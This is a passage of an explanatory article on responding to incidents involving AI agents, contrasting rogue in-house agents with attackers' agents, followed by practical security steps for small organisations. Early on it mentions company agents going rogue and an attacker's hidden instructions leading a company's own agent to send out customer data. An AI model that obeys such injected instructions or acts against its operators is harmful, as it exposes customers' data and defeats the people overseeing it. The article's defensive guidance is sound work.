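A company controls its own agents, so if one goes rogue, staff can stop it, remove its permissions and read the instructions it received. They can't stop an attacker's agents, which typically run on someone else's server, so they have to cut off the access those agents use. After a rogue-agent incident, the company needs to find out why the agent behaved as it did and whether other copies could do the same, whereas after an ARTEX intrusion it needs to find footholds and stolen credentials.

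Some incidents belong in both categories, such as when an attacker's hidden instructions cause the company's own agent to send out customer data. Staff then have to stop the agent and look for the attacker. In the first few minutes they may not know which kind of incident they have.

A playbook can deal with this by having responders check early whether the account belongs to one of the company's own agents. They need a list of those agents showing who owns each one, which accounts it uses and how to stop it. Responders can suspend the account before they know the answer, because that is a sensible first step either way.

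### What a small organisation can adopt

A company with 40 employees and one part-time IT technician can't follow CISA's federal playbooks as written. It has no security operations centre to run a sandbox and nobody to keep a detailed incident timeline while also fixing the servers. But it doesn't need most of what the playbooks prescribe. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use whichever response model suits them, and note that responders may be employees, contractors or outside specialists available when needed.

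Outside help is probably the most important thing to arrange, especially for nights. Nelson and colleagues point out that a provider that monitors many customers may also recognise an attack on one and use what it learns to protect the others. This is especially useful against agents that attack hundreds of organisations within days.

The contract should say what the provider may do without asking. A dental practice, for instance, could agree to the following terms:

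- The provider may end sessions, disable staff accounts and isolate reception computers at any hour, and tells the practice manager afterwards.
- It must telephone the manager before it disconnects the patient-records server.
- If nobody answers within 15 minutes, it may block that server's outgoing internet traffic but must leave the server running.
- It may revoke its own access to the practice's systems if someone has compromised the provider itself.

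The last term is there because an outside provider is also a risk. Nelson and colleagues warn that providers often have privileged access and that organisations should plan for malicious insiders and for a compromise of the provider. The practice should therefore have its own emergency administrator account that the provider can't disable, and it should know how to remove the provider's access.

It should also ask how many customers share the night staff. If three analysts cover 200 customers and an agent attacks 30 of them in one night, each analyst has ten emergencies. A provider that relies on a phone call for every decision would fall behind quickly. Automatic containment is more valuable to these customers than to a large company with its own analysts.

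Many small organisations can do the following with products they already have:

1. Remove remote-access pages and old services from the internet, and turn on automatic updates.
2. Require passkeys or hardware keys, starting with administrators and email.
3. Turn on the automatic isolation of laptops in the security software, if it has that feature.
4. Keep a backup that the ordinary administrator account can't delete. Kutscher recommends separating backups from the company directory and using immutable storage, which prevents changes to stored copies for a set period.
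5. Write a one-page list like the water utility's and add whom to call. Print it, because the shared drive may be unavailable.
6. Call the night number once, at night, and restore one file from the backup.

The list leaves out sandboxes, custom detection rules and watching the intruder. A small organisation that finds an intruder should contain the intrusion, preserve the affected machines if possible, and call for help. It may lose some evidence that a larger team would have collected, but that is a reasonable trade-off for stopping the attack sooner.

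Some organisations can't afford even a shared monitoring contract. In Zurier, Harry Thomas of Frenos asks the federal government to give small operators access to regional responders who understand industrial systems. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens wants it to supply detection rules that work in tools these organisations already own. Until such help exists, the cheapest protection is to give attackers fewer ways in. A rural water utility that keeps its supplier's remote connection switched off except during repairs closes that route for most of the year, including nights when nobody is monitoring the network.
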